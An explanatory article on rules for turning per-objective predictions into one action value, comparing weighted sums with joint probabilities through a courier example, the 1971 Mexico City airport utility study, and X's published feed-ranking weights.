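# Combining predictions about separate objectives into one value for an action

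## Turning several predictions into one value

Many decisions involve several objectives. For example, a courier wants a parcel to arrive on time and undamaged, and a chemist wants a molecule that binds its target without harming the patient. The person or program making the choice often has a separate prediction for each objective and must use those predictions to choose one action.

The problem involves candidate actions and two or more objectives, called criteria in some fields, which are things an action should achieve or avoid, each judged separately. For each action and objective, a predictor gives either the probability that the action will meet the objective or its expected score on that objective. The predictor may be a statistical model, one output of a neural network, a language model acting as a judge, or a human expert. A combination rule then turns each action's predictions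 into a single value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The choice of rule matters when some actions do better on one objective but worse on another. If one action beats all the others on every objective, almost any sensible rule will pick it.

Two common rules are the weighted expected sum and the joint probability. The weighted expected sum multiplies each prediction by a weight representing the importance of its objective, then adds the results. With predictions p₁ to pₘ and weights w₁ to wₘ, the value is w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ. This rule allows compensation, meaning that a gain on one objective can make up for a failure on another. The joint probability is the probability that the action meets all the objectives on the same occasion, so an occasion with even one failure adds nothing to the value.

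### One example, two answers

Suppose the courier has a fragile parcel and can take one of two roads. Action A is the fast, rough road, with a probability of 0.95 of arriving by noon and 0.60 of arriving intact. Action B is the slower, smoother road, with a probability of 0.77 for each objective. With a weight of 1 on both objectives, A has a value of 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 and B has a value of 0.77 + 0.77 = 1.54, so A ranks slightly higher.

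The courier needs more than the separate probabilities to calculate the joint probability. The easiest assumption is that the two objectives are independent, meaning that once the road is fixed, knowing whether the parcel arrived by noon doesn't change the probability that it arrived intact. The joint probability is then the product of the separate probabilities, which is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.570 for A and 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.593 for B, so B now ranks higher.

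The reversal happens because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Multiplication therefore favours an action that does fairly well on both objectives over one that does very well on one and poorly on the other. Which action the courier should choose depends on how much a late but intact parcel is worth to the customer.

### Outcome correlation and the sum

Independence is an assumption about outcome correlation, the tendency of an action to meet or miss its objectives together. Rain on road B might both delay the van and soak the parcel, so that the failures fall on the same days. Or the driver might have to speed to arrive by noon, and speeding breaks things, so that the failures fall on different days. Write q for the probability that the action meets both objectives. Every trip ends in one of four ways:

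| Outcome | Probability | Objectives achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On time and intact | q | 2 |
| On time, broken | p₁ − q | 1 |
| Late, intact | p₂ − q | 1 |
| Late and broken | 1 − p₁ − p₂ + q | 0 |

The expected number of objectives achieved is 2q + (p₁ − q) + (p₂ − q) = p₁ + p₂. The q cancels, and it also cancels when the objectives have unequal weights: (w₁ + w₂)q + w₁(p₁ − q) + w₂(p₂ − q) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂. This follows from the linearity of expectation, which says that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent.

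A hundred trips on road B make it concrete. If failures avoid each other as far as they can, 54 trips succeed on both objectives and 46 on exactly one, for a total of 154 successes. If failures always coincide, 77 trips succeed on both and 23 on neither, and the total is again 154. An agent that really does value actions by a weighted sum can ignore outcome correlation completely. (If it first puts the total through some curve, say one that punishes very bad trips more than proportionally, the q comes back.)

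The same split occurs in multilabel classification, where a program attaches several labels to one item. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that a program can minimize the average number of wrong labels by attaching each label whose probability exceeds one half, whether or not the labels are independent. To maximize the chance that the whole set is right, the program must choose the most probable combination of labels, which requires taking the dependence between them into account.

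### Bounds on the joint probability

The four-row table also shows how much the separate probabilities reveal about q. No probability can be negative. The second and third rows therefore require that q be no larger than p₁ or p₂, and the last row requires that q be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Together:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ q ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

These are the Fréchet bounds. They cannot be tightened without more information, because each bound is the exact value under some pattern of dependence.

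| | By noon | Intact | Sum | Product | Lowest joint | Highest joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.570 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.593 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

A's range is narrow because on-time arrival is nearly certain with A, so correlation between the outcomes can change its value only slightly. B's lowest possible value is below A's lowest, and its highest is far above A's highest. Even when all four predictions are exactly right, which action is better can therefore depend entirely on how the outcomes are correlated.

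Even a correlation that most people would call weak can erase B's lead. If φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no outcomes, then q = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For B, this is 0.593 + 0.177φ. If A's objectives are independent, B's lead is gone once φ falls to about −0.13.

When the lower bound on the joint probability is above zero, it equals the equal-weight sum minus 1. An agent that knows nothing about how the two objectives depend on each other, and ranks actions by this lower bound, will therefore rank them exactly as the equal-weight sum does and pick A.

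The probability that all m objectives succeed is at least the sum of their individual probabilities minus (m − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest individual probability. For ten objectives at 0.95 each, the range is 0.50 to 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.599, which is in the lower part of that range, so the product can be far too low if the objectives tend to succeed together.

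Independence is nonetheless a very common assumption that rarely receives scrutiny, according to Iskandar (2026) in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*. Iskandar's example of dependence is a treatment whose benefits and side effects share a biological cause. When nobody can defend a particular model of dependence, Iskandar computes the lowest and highest results over every joint distribution consistent with the separate distributions. This is the calculation above on a larger scale, and here too the range may be too wide to determine which action to choose.

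### Calibration

All this assumes that the predictions can be trusted. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the events forecast at 0.8 should occur. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, starts from a broader definition, under which forecasts are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. Höltgen then proves that if the forecasts are calibrated on every group of events with the same payoff, the sum of the expected payoffs equals the total payoff the agent receives. This result supports the weighted sum. If an agent makes a hundred forecasts of 0.77 for arriving by noon and another hundred of 0.77 for arriving intact, and both sets are calibrated, the forecasts add up to 154 successes, which is the number that occur.

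However, a predictor can be calibrated and still not help in choosing between roads A and B. Höltgen points out that a predictor that gives every case the overall average is calibrated. Such a predictor would give both roads the same number.

A predictor can also be calibrated on one objective but miscalibrated for a particular pair of forecasts. Suppose 60% of roads with a forecast of 0.60 for intact arrival deliver parcels intact. The share may be lower among those that also have a forecast of 0.95 for speed, perhaps because the fastest roads are rougher than the predictor accounts for. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) develops a stricter test, in which a forecaster's probabilities must be calibrated given both its own forecasts and another forecaster's. The same idea applies to predictors of separate objectives, which must meet this stricter standard for the weighted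 sum to give the right value for A in particular.

Even passing that stricter test does not determine the joint probability. Suppose again that a hundred trips on road B all have the same two forecasts of 0.77, and that 77 arrive by noon and 77 arrive intact. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated. Multiplying their forecasts gives 59 trips that arrive both by noon and intact, but the true number can be anything from 54 to 77. Checking each predictor only against its own objective cannot reveal any error in the product.

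In medicine, the usual way to estimate a patient's risk of having two conditions is to build a model for each and multiply their predictions. *Clinical Prediction Models to Predict the Risk of Multiple Binary Outcomes* (Martin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) measured the error this causes when the outcomes are dependent. In one simulation, two outcomes had overall rates of 29% and 23%. As the researchers increased the dependence between them, the share of patients with both rose from 6.5% to 16.1%. Each model stayed calibrated for its own outcome, but the product of their predictions fell further below the true joint risk.

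The team then used records of 24,459 intensive care admissions to predict kidney injury and a stay of more than five days. Kidney injury occurred in 16.1% of admissions, a long stay in 20.3%, and both in 4.46%. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 3.3%. The models multiplied each patient's two predicted risks, which is a fairer test, and still significantly under-predicted the joint outcome, even though the correlation between the two outcomes was only 0.08.

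Multiplying the predictions is valid if the outcomes are independent given the information the predictors use. Two medical conditions may occur together in the population simply because both are common in old age, but models that include age already account for that. The product is wrong if some dependence remains. An agent therefore needs the correlation among cases with the same predictions, rather than the correlation across past results for many different actions.

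The direct remedy is to predict the joint outcome. Martin and colleagues tested one method that multiplies the probability of the first outcome by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. This is valid whether or not the outcomes are independent. If 90% of the on-time parcels on road B are intact, the joint probability is 0.77 × 0.90 = 0.693. Another method treats each combination of outcomes as a separate category. Both methods were well calibrated on the joint risk, but the number of combinations doubles with every added objective.

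A language model can be asked for the joint probability directly, but its answers to separate questions may be inconsistent with each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes this inconsistency as typical of forecasters built on language models, because users query them separately for each event and no mechanism enforces consistency. Calibration doesn't help much. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model whose developer trained it to return calibrated probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and the statement's negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, and its probabilities for three labels, of which exactly one applied, added up to 1.14.

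Questions about joint events seem to make this worse. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of stock movements, treated the answers as betting odds, and computed the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee, which is zero if the answers are coherent. At least one of the probabilities must change by that amount to make the set coherent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, the guaranteed profit was 0.0021 on questions about one stock. Adding joint questions about two stocks raised it by 0.0024. Part of that rise could come from asking more questions, which leaves more room for contradiction, but a comparison with equal numbers of questions also suggested that joint questions increase incoherence.

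Discrepancies of that size are harmless for the courier, because B's lead in the product is 0.023. But the least coherent model scored 0.199 on the single-stock questions alone. Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate, so the agent also has to check any joint forecast against how often the objectives actually succeed together.

### Errors in the predictions

Small errors in the predictions can flip either ranking. In the sum, an error in one prediction changes the value by the size of the error times the weight. If A's 0.60 is really 0.57, its sum is 1.52 and B wins. In the product, an error changes the value by the size of the error times the other prediction. If one of B's 0.77s is really 0.73, its product is 0.562 and A wins. Neither error changes the other rule's ranking, because each lowers the value of an action that was already behind under that rule. How accurate the predictors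 need to be therefore depends on the rule and on how close the leading actions are. The winning action is also more likely than the others to have been overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

Multiplying many predictions also compounds their proportional errors. If ten predictions are each too high by 2% of their true values, their product is about 22% too high.

Predictors' errors can also be correlated, meaning that the predictors tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same action. This is different from correlation between outcomes. Suppose both of the courier's predictors rely on an old map that shows road B as newly paved. Both forecasts for B will be too optimistic, even if lateness and breakage are unrelated on any given day. Outcomes can also be correlated when both predictors are flawless, for example on a road where rain causes both lateness and breakage.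 Measuring one kind of correlation therefore gives no estimate of the other.

Outcome correlation drops out of the sum, as the algebra showed, but error correlation affects how far off the sum is. If each prediction for an action is typically off by 0.02, the equal-weight sum is typically off by about 0.028 when the errors are unrelated, because they partly cancel, and by 0.04 when they always agree. Both amounts are larger than A's lead over B in the sum, which is 0.01. An error that raises every action's sum by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but the old map is harmful because it raises only B's sum.

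Shared errors are easy to confuse with dependence between the objectives themselves, because an agent usually sees only that the scores rise and fall together. A grader's marks for grammar and argument may agree because good writers are good at both, or because a favourable first impression has raised both marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of 12 language models that graded 2,377 essays, uses the psychologists' term halo for the correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the writers' true ability explains. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the halo. Separate calls are therefore a sensible but partial precaution against shared errors, and they do nothing about dependence between the objectives.

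## An airport siting study: when a weighted sum is the right rule

Decision analysts have a standard method for finding how much a late but intact parcel is worth to the courier's customer. They ask the customer to choose between simple gambles, then work out from the choices which combination rule fits. A well-known early use of the method was a study of where to build an airport.

In the summer of 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend a plan for Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. It could enlarge the existing airport at Texcoco, on the edge of the city, or build a new one at Zumpango, about 25 miles to the north. It could also split domestic, international and military flights between the two. Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa and Richard de Neufville advised the ministry. In *Airport Development for Mexico City*, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) say the consultants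 spent a total of 50 man-days on the work.

*A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) describes the first model, which compared strategies on six attributes (the scales on which an analyst measures objectives): cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and access time. A second model added less tangible factors, such as political effects, prestige and the freedom to change course later. The ministry eventually recommended developing Zumpango in phases. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) reports that the work had a major effect on the ministry's recommendations to the president, but how much it influenced the final decision is unclear.

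### From interviews to numbers

The analysts needed probabilities, a utility scale for each attribute, and weights. *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Using Multiattribute Utility Functions* (Sicherman, 1975) explains how they got them. Sicherman, a student of Keeney's, later reworked the study to demonstrate a program.

The analysts used the fractile method to assess the probabilities. For each option and attribute, the assessor names the value that the result has, say, a 25% chance of falling below, then the value for 50%, and so on until the points trace a curve. The analysts treated the attributes as independent of each other to keep the calculations manageable.

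A utility scale runs from 0 for the worst level of an attribute to 1 for the best. For travel time to the airport, the worst level was 90 minutes and the best was 12. In Sicherman's version, the decision maker is indifferent between a guaranteed 62-minute trip and a coin toss between 12 and 90 minutes, so 62 minutes has a utility of 0.5. The coin toss averages 51 minutes, so this decision maker will accept a longer trip on average to avoid the risk of a 90-minute one.

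The weights also came from a gamble. Imagine an airport with the best capacity and the worst level of everything else. The alternative is a gamble that gives the best level of everything with probability p, and otherwise the worst level of everything. The p that makes the two equally attractive is the weight for capacity. The person answering for the first model was Mexico's Director of Airports. The weights in Sicherman's version were:

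| Attribute | Worst to best level | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost, million pesos | 4,000 to 500 | 0.48 |
| Capacity, aircraft operations per hour | separate ranges for 1975, 1985 and 1995 | 0.60 |
| Access time, minutes | 90 to 12 | 0.10 |
| People killed or seriously injured per aircraft accident | 1,000 to 1 | 0.35 |
| People displaced | 250,000 to 2,500 | 0.18 |
| People exposed to heavy noise, thousands | 1,500 to 2 | 0.18 |

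These weights add up to 1.89. In a weighted sum they would have to add up to 1, because an airport with the best level of everything has a utility of 1 by definition. So a weighted sum doesn't fit the answers.

### The gamble test

A weighted sum is right when a decision maker's preferences satisfy additive independence. This means their preferences between gambles depend only on the separate probabilities for each attribute, not on which results occur together.

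The test for two objectives takes one question. Offer the courier's customer two coin tosses:

- Heads, the parcel arrives on time and intact. Tails, it arrives late and broken.
- Heads, it arrives on time but broken. Tails, it arrives late but intact.

Each objective is met half the time in both coin tosses. The tosses differ only in q, the probability of meeting both objectives, which is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. A customer who is indifferent between them doesn't care how the outcomes are correlated.

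That indifference also justifies adding. Let a late and broken parcel be worth 0, an on-time broken one w₁, and a late intact one w₂. The first coin toss is then worth half the value of a parcel that is both on time and intact, and the second is worth (w₁ + w₂)/2. If the customer is indifferent between the tosses, the on-time intact parcel must be worth w₁ + w₂. The earlier algebra, in which q cancelled and left w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, relied on this assumption.

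Many customers would fail the test. If the parcel is a wedding cake, a late one is as useless as a smashed one, so the first coin toss is clearly better. If it holds two weeks' worth of medicine, the customer may prefer the second toss, since it never ends in complete failure. The customer most likely to be indifferent is a business whose contract pays it a fixed sum for punctuality and a separate fixed sum for good condition.

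For attributes with many levels, such as cost, the indifference has to hold whichever two levels stand in for good and bad. It also has to be indifference between gambles, because a sum can rank outcomes correctly when they are known for certain and still rank gambles wrongly. In one application in Keeney's survey, a researcher named Roche interviewed nine school officials and committee members about the share of pupils at or above grade level in four subjects. The trade-off between any two subjects didn't depend on the other two, so Roche could build an additive function that ranked results known for certain. Keeney warns that such a function isn't necessarily appropriate when the results are uncertain. An official might rank schools by the total of the four percentages and still dislike a budget under which all four could fall sharply together.

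### The multiplicative form

When additive independence fails, the analyst needs a rule that represents how the objectives interact, preferably without having to ask for the value of every combination of outcomes. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives conditions that narrow the choice to two forms. The airport study illustrates these conditions, with cost as the reference attribute.

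First, the trade-off between cost and any other attribute must not depend on the remaining four. If the director would pay 200 million pesos to cut ten minutes from the journey, that should hold at a noisy airport as well as a quiet one. Analysts call this preferential independence. Second, choices between gambles on cost alone must not depend on the levels of the other attributes, which is utility independence. That makes six conditions for six attributes, and none of them requires anyone to think about more than two attributes at once. If they hold, the utility function is either a weighted sum or has this form:

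1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kk₆u₆)

Here u is the overall utility, u₁ to u₆ are the utilities on the separate scales, and k₁ to k₆ are the weights. The weights determine K. When every attribute is at its best, all the utilities are 1, so K must satisfy 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁) … (1 + Kk₆). For the airport this gives K = −0.877.

Two attributes make it easier to see what K does. With the others at their worst, the formula becomes:

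u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂

The last term is the interaction. If the weights add up to more than 1, K is negative and two good results together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. If the weights add up to less than 1, K is positive and the two results together are worth more than that sum. If they add up to exactly 1, the interaction term is zero and the rule is a weighted sum. Under the six conditions, a single gamble test on one pair of attributes with weights above zero is therefore enough to decide between the two forms.

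The airport weights fail that test by a wide margin. Having both cost and safety at their best is worth 0.48 + 0.35 − 0.147 = 0.683, so a coin toss between both and neither is worth 0.341. A coin toss that always gives exactly one of them is worth 0.415, so a director with these weights should prefer it.

Choosing a multiplicative or an additive form can change which option ranks higher, even when nothing is uncertain. Sicherman compared two invented options. The first had the best cost, capacity and access time but the worst safety, displacement and noise. The second was halfway between worst and best on everything. The multiplicative form ranked the first option higher, by 0.855 to 0.841. An additive form with weights in the same proportions ranked the second higher, by 0.679 to 0.624.

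The multiplicative rule favoured the lopsided option because K is negative. Three excellent results already bring the airport close to the maximum utility, so the three terrible ones can lower its utility only a little. This rule therefore allows more compensation than the sum does. Multiplying the courier's probabilities favoured the balanced option, so you can't tell from the name "multiplicative" whether a rule allows compensation.

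It also means that correlation between outcomes affects the airport's value, although the analysts assumed the outcomes were independent. Suppose cost and safety each have a 50% chance of being at their best and are otherwise at their worst, and the other four attributes are at their worst. If q is the probability that cost and safety are both at their best, the expected utility is 0.415 − 0.147q. This is 0.378 if the two are independent, but it can range from 0.341 to 0.415 depending on how they are correlated. Assuming independence could therefore cause an error of up to 0.037, more than twice the gap between Sicherman's two options under the multiplicative form. This is an extreme case, and the possible error shrinks to about 0.011 when the other four attributes are at their best. Still, independence is doubtful for some of these attributes. For example, if the city grew faster than expected,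 there would probably be more people to displace and more living under the flight paths.

### The courier's two roads again

For two objectives that an action either meets or misses, the general rule is short. Give a value of 0 to meeting neither and 1 to meeting both, and let k₁ and k₂ be the values of meeting only the first or only the second. The value of an action is then:

k₁p₁ + k₂p₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)q

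Suppose the customer values either success alone at 0.4. Having both is then worth 0.2 more than the two separate values combined, so the rule is 0.4p₁ + 0.4p₂ + 0.2q. In the multiplicative form, K is 1.25. The courier can obtain the 0.4 by asking the customer what chance of a perfect delivery, with total failure otherwise, would be as good as a parcel certain to arrive on time but broken. This is the same kind of question that the director answered.

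The weighted sum and the joint probability are both special cases of this rule. The table gives the values of road A (0.95 on time, 0.60 intact) and road B (0.77 for both) for four customers, assuming the outcomes are independent.

| What the customer wants | One success alone | Extra for both | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each success for its own sake | 0.5 | 0 | 0.775 | 0.770 |
| Each success, and preferably both | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.734 | 0.735 |
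| Both or nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.570 | 0.593 |
| At least one | 1 | −1 | 0.980 | 0.947 |

The second customer's ranking of A and B is very close to changing. A would be better if the extra value for both were less than about 0.18, with the rest split equally. The ranking is also very sensitive to correlation. If A's outcomes are independent, a correlation of −0.02 between B's outcomes would make A better for this customer, compared with −0.13 for the all-or-nothing customer. Over all possible correlations, A is worth between 0.730 and 0.740 to the second customer, and B between 0.724 and 0.770. So if the courier knows nothing about how B's failures are correlated, choosing B could gain more than it could lose, but B is not guaranteed to be better.

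### Utility as a set of targets

Probabilities of success fit naturally into this framework, but airport costs and travel times are matters of degree. Target-oriented utility expresses these as probabilities of success too. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) shows that Leonard Savage's axioms, the standard foundation for maximizing expected utility, also imply choosing the action most likely to meet a target, which may itself be uncertain.

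On the director's scale for access time, a journey of 62 minutes has a utility of 0.5. One can read that number as a 50% chance that 62 minutes is good enough, as if the director had an acceptable journey time in mind but didn't know exactly what it was. Any utility scale that rises steadily from 0 to 1 can be read this way, provided that the uncertainty about the target is independent of the uncertainty about the result.

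Bordley and Kirkwood extended the idea to several objectives in *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* (2004). In their model, utility depends only on which targets the action meets. They compare some of the resulting preferences to the ways machines fail. The customer who needs both successes is like a machine with its parts in series, which stops when any part fails, while the customer who is happy with either is like a machine with its parts in parallel, which runs as long as one part works. Their utility functions are equivalent to conventional ones, so the advantage is mainly practical. An engineer who struggles with questions about gambles may find it easy to say whether a product that misses one specification would still sell.

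The sign of the last term in the courier's formula determines how correlation affects the action's value. If the extra value for meeting both targets is positive, the action is worth more when the successes coincide more often, and if it is negative, the action is worth less. This holds only when the separate probabilities stay fixed, so a change that makes the successes coincide more often but lowers each one's probability may still be a bad idea.

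Uncertain targets can create correlation even when the results are independent. Suppose half of the courier's customers are strict about both time and condition, and half are easygoing about both. On road B, a parcel has a 0.60 chance of satisfying a strict customer on each objective and a 0.94 chance of satisfying an easygoing one. The average for each objective is still 0.77, but the probability of satisfying a customer on both is (0.36 + 0.884)/2 = 0.622, compared with 0.593 from multiplying the averages. A predictor without information about the customer's type will not capture this difference.

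Ten targets have 1,023 combinations with at least one success, and each could have its own value. The multiplicative form avoids setting all these values separately by using one K for every interaction, but then all the interactions must have the same sign, so two objectives can't be substitutes for each other while two others are only useful together. A compromise is to use one number for each target and one for each pair, which takes 55 numbers for ten targets. *Robust multilinear target-based decision analysis considering high-dimensional interactions* (Feng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a target-based function built on pairwise interactions and checks how robust its results are when the targets and parameters are uncertain.

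### What a weight means

A common objection to all of these rules is that the weights are arbitrary. The airport table seems to support this objection, because safety has a weight of 0.35 and cost has 0.48, as if the director cared more about money than about lives.

A weight in this method measures the value of moving from the worst level to the best level in the table, not how important something is in general. The cost weight is for saving 3,500 million pesos, and the safety weight is for reducing the number of people killed or seriously injured in an accident from 1,000 to 1. In one of the comparisons Sicherman entered, a reduction from 800 to 300 casualties is worth an increase in cost from 1,000 to 2,500 million pesos. Because the trade-off is stated in casualties and pesos, a person who disagrees with it can see what they are disagreeing with.

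Weights therefore have to change when the ranges change. Suppose an analyst uses a weighted sum in which every peso counts equally, then learns that no option will cost more than 2,250 million pesos, which halves the cost range. If the analyst stretches the utility scale to fit the new range but keeps the old weight, every peso counts twice as much as before, so the weight for cost should be halved relative to the others. A person who rates the importance of cost from 1 to 10 is likely to give the same rating for both ranges, and that rating will be wrong for at least one of them.

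Decision analysts accept this point and respond by stating the range in every question. For the courier, the range is always from certain failure to certain success, so this problem doesn't arise. It comes back if someone redefines success, for instance by moving the deadline from noon to five o'clock.

A harder objection is that people give unstable answers even when the ranges are clear. Sicherman partly concedes this, since the standard questions involve extreme levels that the decision maker may find very hard to imagine, and the gamble used to set the airport weights involved all six attributes at once. Sicherman proposed asking about more ordinary levels, having the program calculate what the answers imply, and showing the result to the decision maker for correction. In the demonstration, one comparison implied that cost should have 1.40 times the weight of safety, compared with 1.37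 under the existing weights. Another implied that all the weights should be 3% lower. These results agree closely with the existing weights, but they came from a simulated run of a finished study, so they are weak evidence that the director would have answered as consistently.

Keeney's survey has somewhat better evidence. In a study of landing safety, 20 US Air Force pilots answered the questions needed to build their utility functions, then chose one situation from each of 40 pairs. The researchers judged the match between the functions and the choices satisfactory. In another study, of treatments for cleft lip and palate, 89 clinicians and 30 parents had similar preferences. Neither result would be likely if the answers were mostly noise, though agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

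An analyst can also calculate how wrong a weight would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the courier's customer passes the gamble test, and let w be the weight on punctuality and 1 − w the weight on condition. Road A is better if w is above 0.486. A customer who says 0.50 might easily have said 0.45, and B would then be the right choice. But choosing A would lose little value, because at 0.45 A is worth 0.758 and B is worth 0.770.

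Using the wrong form can do much more harm. If the customer needs the parcel both on time and intact, and B's late and damaged deliveries are always the same ones, a courier who chooses A for its higher sum has a probability of meeting both needs at least 0.17 lower than with B.

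## The X feed: adding up predicted reactions

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, uses a weighted sum to choose the posts in its main feed, For You. The candidate actions are the posts that X could show to a particular viewer. The objectives are to get some reactions from the viewer, such as a like, and to avoid others, such as a report to the moderators.

X (2026) explains the calculation in the documentation for its public code. A neural network called Phoenix uses the viewer's history of likes, replies and other activity to predict the probability of each of 15 reactions to a post. The post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities, with positive weights for reactions that X wants and negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

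Phoenix scores each post separately, so a post's total doesn't depend on which other posts are competing with it. Adding up the predictions assumes additive independence, the condition that the airport director's answers didn't meet. Under this assumption, a like and a reply from the same viewer are together worth the sum of what each would be worth alone.

### The published weights

The code that X released in May 2026 had no numerical weights, but X added them in August. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company could now run the ranker, according to an extract in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson then picked out the main weights, which Social Media Today repeated in rounded form. The table takes the unrounded figures from Foreground Digital's *X published the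 real rules of reach* (2026) and the 2023 figures from PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media tools. A dash means the list had no separate weight for that reaction.

| Reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | – |
| Copying the link to share it | – | 20 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
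| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 a single weight of −74 covered all negative feedback except reports. By August 2026 the model was making about sixty predictions, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code. Some are expected amounts instead of probabilities. For example, predicted viewing time has a weight of 0.004. If the model outputs it in plain seconds, 25 seconds would add as much as a 20% chance of a like.

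X changes the weights often. The first set published in 2023 made a reply worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, and the 13.5 in the table comes from a later version. In early December 2026, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reported that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72, while the weight for a report was still −234. The "not interested" weight had changed four times since August, and the first two changes were increases of exactly 10%, which looks like someone adjusting it by hand. Several Slashdot commenters pointed out that outsiders can't confirm that the live site uses the published numbers. The examples below use the August weights.

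### One report and 468 likes

The weights multiply the probabilities of what one viewer will do next, and the formula doesn't count what other people have already done. If someone reports a post that has 468 likes, the formula doesn't subtract anything from the post's score. After the August release, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. According to JOPR, a long comment in the code explains why this is wrong.

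The claim is correct when restated in terms of probabilities. If this viewer's probability of reporting the post rises by 0.001, their probability of liking it must rise by 0.468 to keep the score the same. Past reports may still affect a post indirectly, for example through moderation or the data X uses to train the model.

According to the comments in the code, the size of a weight depends on how much X values the reaction and how often it happens. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would make almost no difference to the ranking.

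The second reason is odd if the score is supposed to be an expected value. The probability already accounts for how rare an event is, so the weight should represent only how good or bad the event would be. If a report were ten times as bad as a like is good, its weight would be −5. Reports would then have little effect on the ranking, which would be correct because they would do little harm overall.

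A larger weight makes sense if each report suggests that many other viewers also disliked the post. Suppose that for every viewer who reports a post, about 46 others dislike it just as much but scroll past. The expected harm is then about 47 times the harm to the viewers who report it, and multiplying −5 by 47 gives roughly the −234 that X uses. This works only if the number of silent objectors per report is similar for all posts. The larger weight would overstate the harm of a post whose critics report everything they dislike.

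Each weight reflects how rare a reaction is as well as how good or bad X considers it. A mute has a larger negative weight than a block, but that doesn't mean X considers a mute worse.

### A worked example

Suppose Phoenix predicts that a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking a post, a 0.01 chance of replying and a 0.0003 chance of reporting it. Ignoring every other reaction, the score is:

0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0003 = 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0702 = 0.0298

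A reaction that happens three times in ten thousand views has a larger effect on this score than the likes do.

The program then adjusts the total before it builds the feed. JOPR lists five steps, in this order:

1. The program squeezes negative totals into a narrow band just above zero and keeps them in the same order. Without this step, the discounts that follow would help bad posts, since multiplying −0.04 by 0.75 gives −0.03.
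2. It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about 15th or 16th place.
3. It reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, with a minimum of 25%.
4. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. The same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows.
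5. Among roughly the top 150 posts, it trades some score for variety, so that similar posts don't fill the feed.

The third and fifth steps are needed because the sum is calculated for each post separately, but the viewer sees a whole feed. Two posts about the same football match might each be worth showing, but the second adds less once the viewer has seen the first.

### How a prediction error affects the score

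Suppose the report predictor gives 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.0003. The report term shrinks from −0.0702 to −0.0234, and the score rises from 0.0298 to 0.0766. A competing post with a score of 0.05 should have ranked above this one but now ranks below it. The error adds 0.0468 to the score, while the discount for strangers would take only 0.019 off the inflated score.

As in the courier's sum, each error is multiplied by its weight. If pᵢ is the true probability of reaction i and eᵢ is the error in its prediction, the score is Σ wᵢ(pᵢ + eᵢ) = Σ wᵢpᵢ + Σ wᵢeᵢ, and the last term is the total error. An error of 0.0002 in the report probability moves the score as far as an error of 0.0936 in the like probability. The report predictor therefore has to be 468 times as precise as the like predictor for their errors to affect the score equally, though 468 is the wrong rate of exchange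 between reports and likes themselves.

A prediction that is 10% too high changes the score by 10% of that reaction's term, which is 0.007 for reports and 0.005 for likes in this example. These amounts are similar because the large weight on reports offsets their small probability. But it takes far more data to estimate a rare reaction's probability to within 10%. Measuring a rate of 0.10 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 900 views, while a rate of 0.0003 takes about 333,000.

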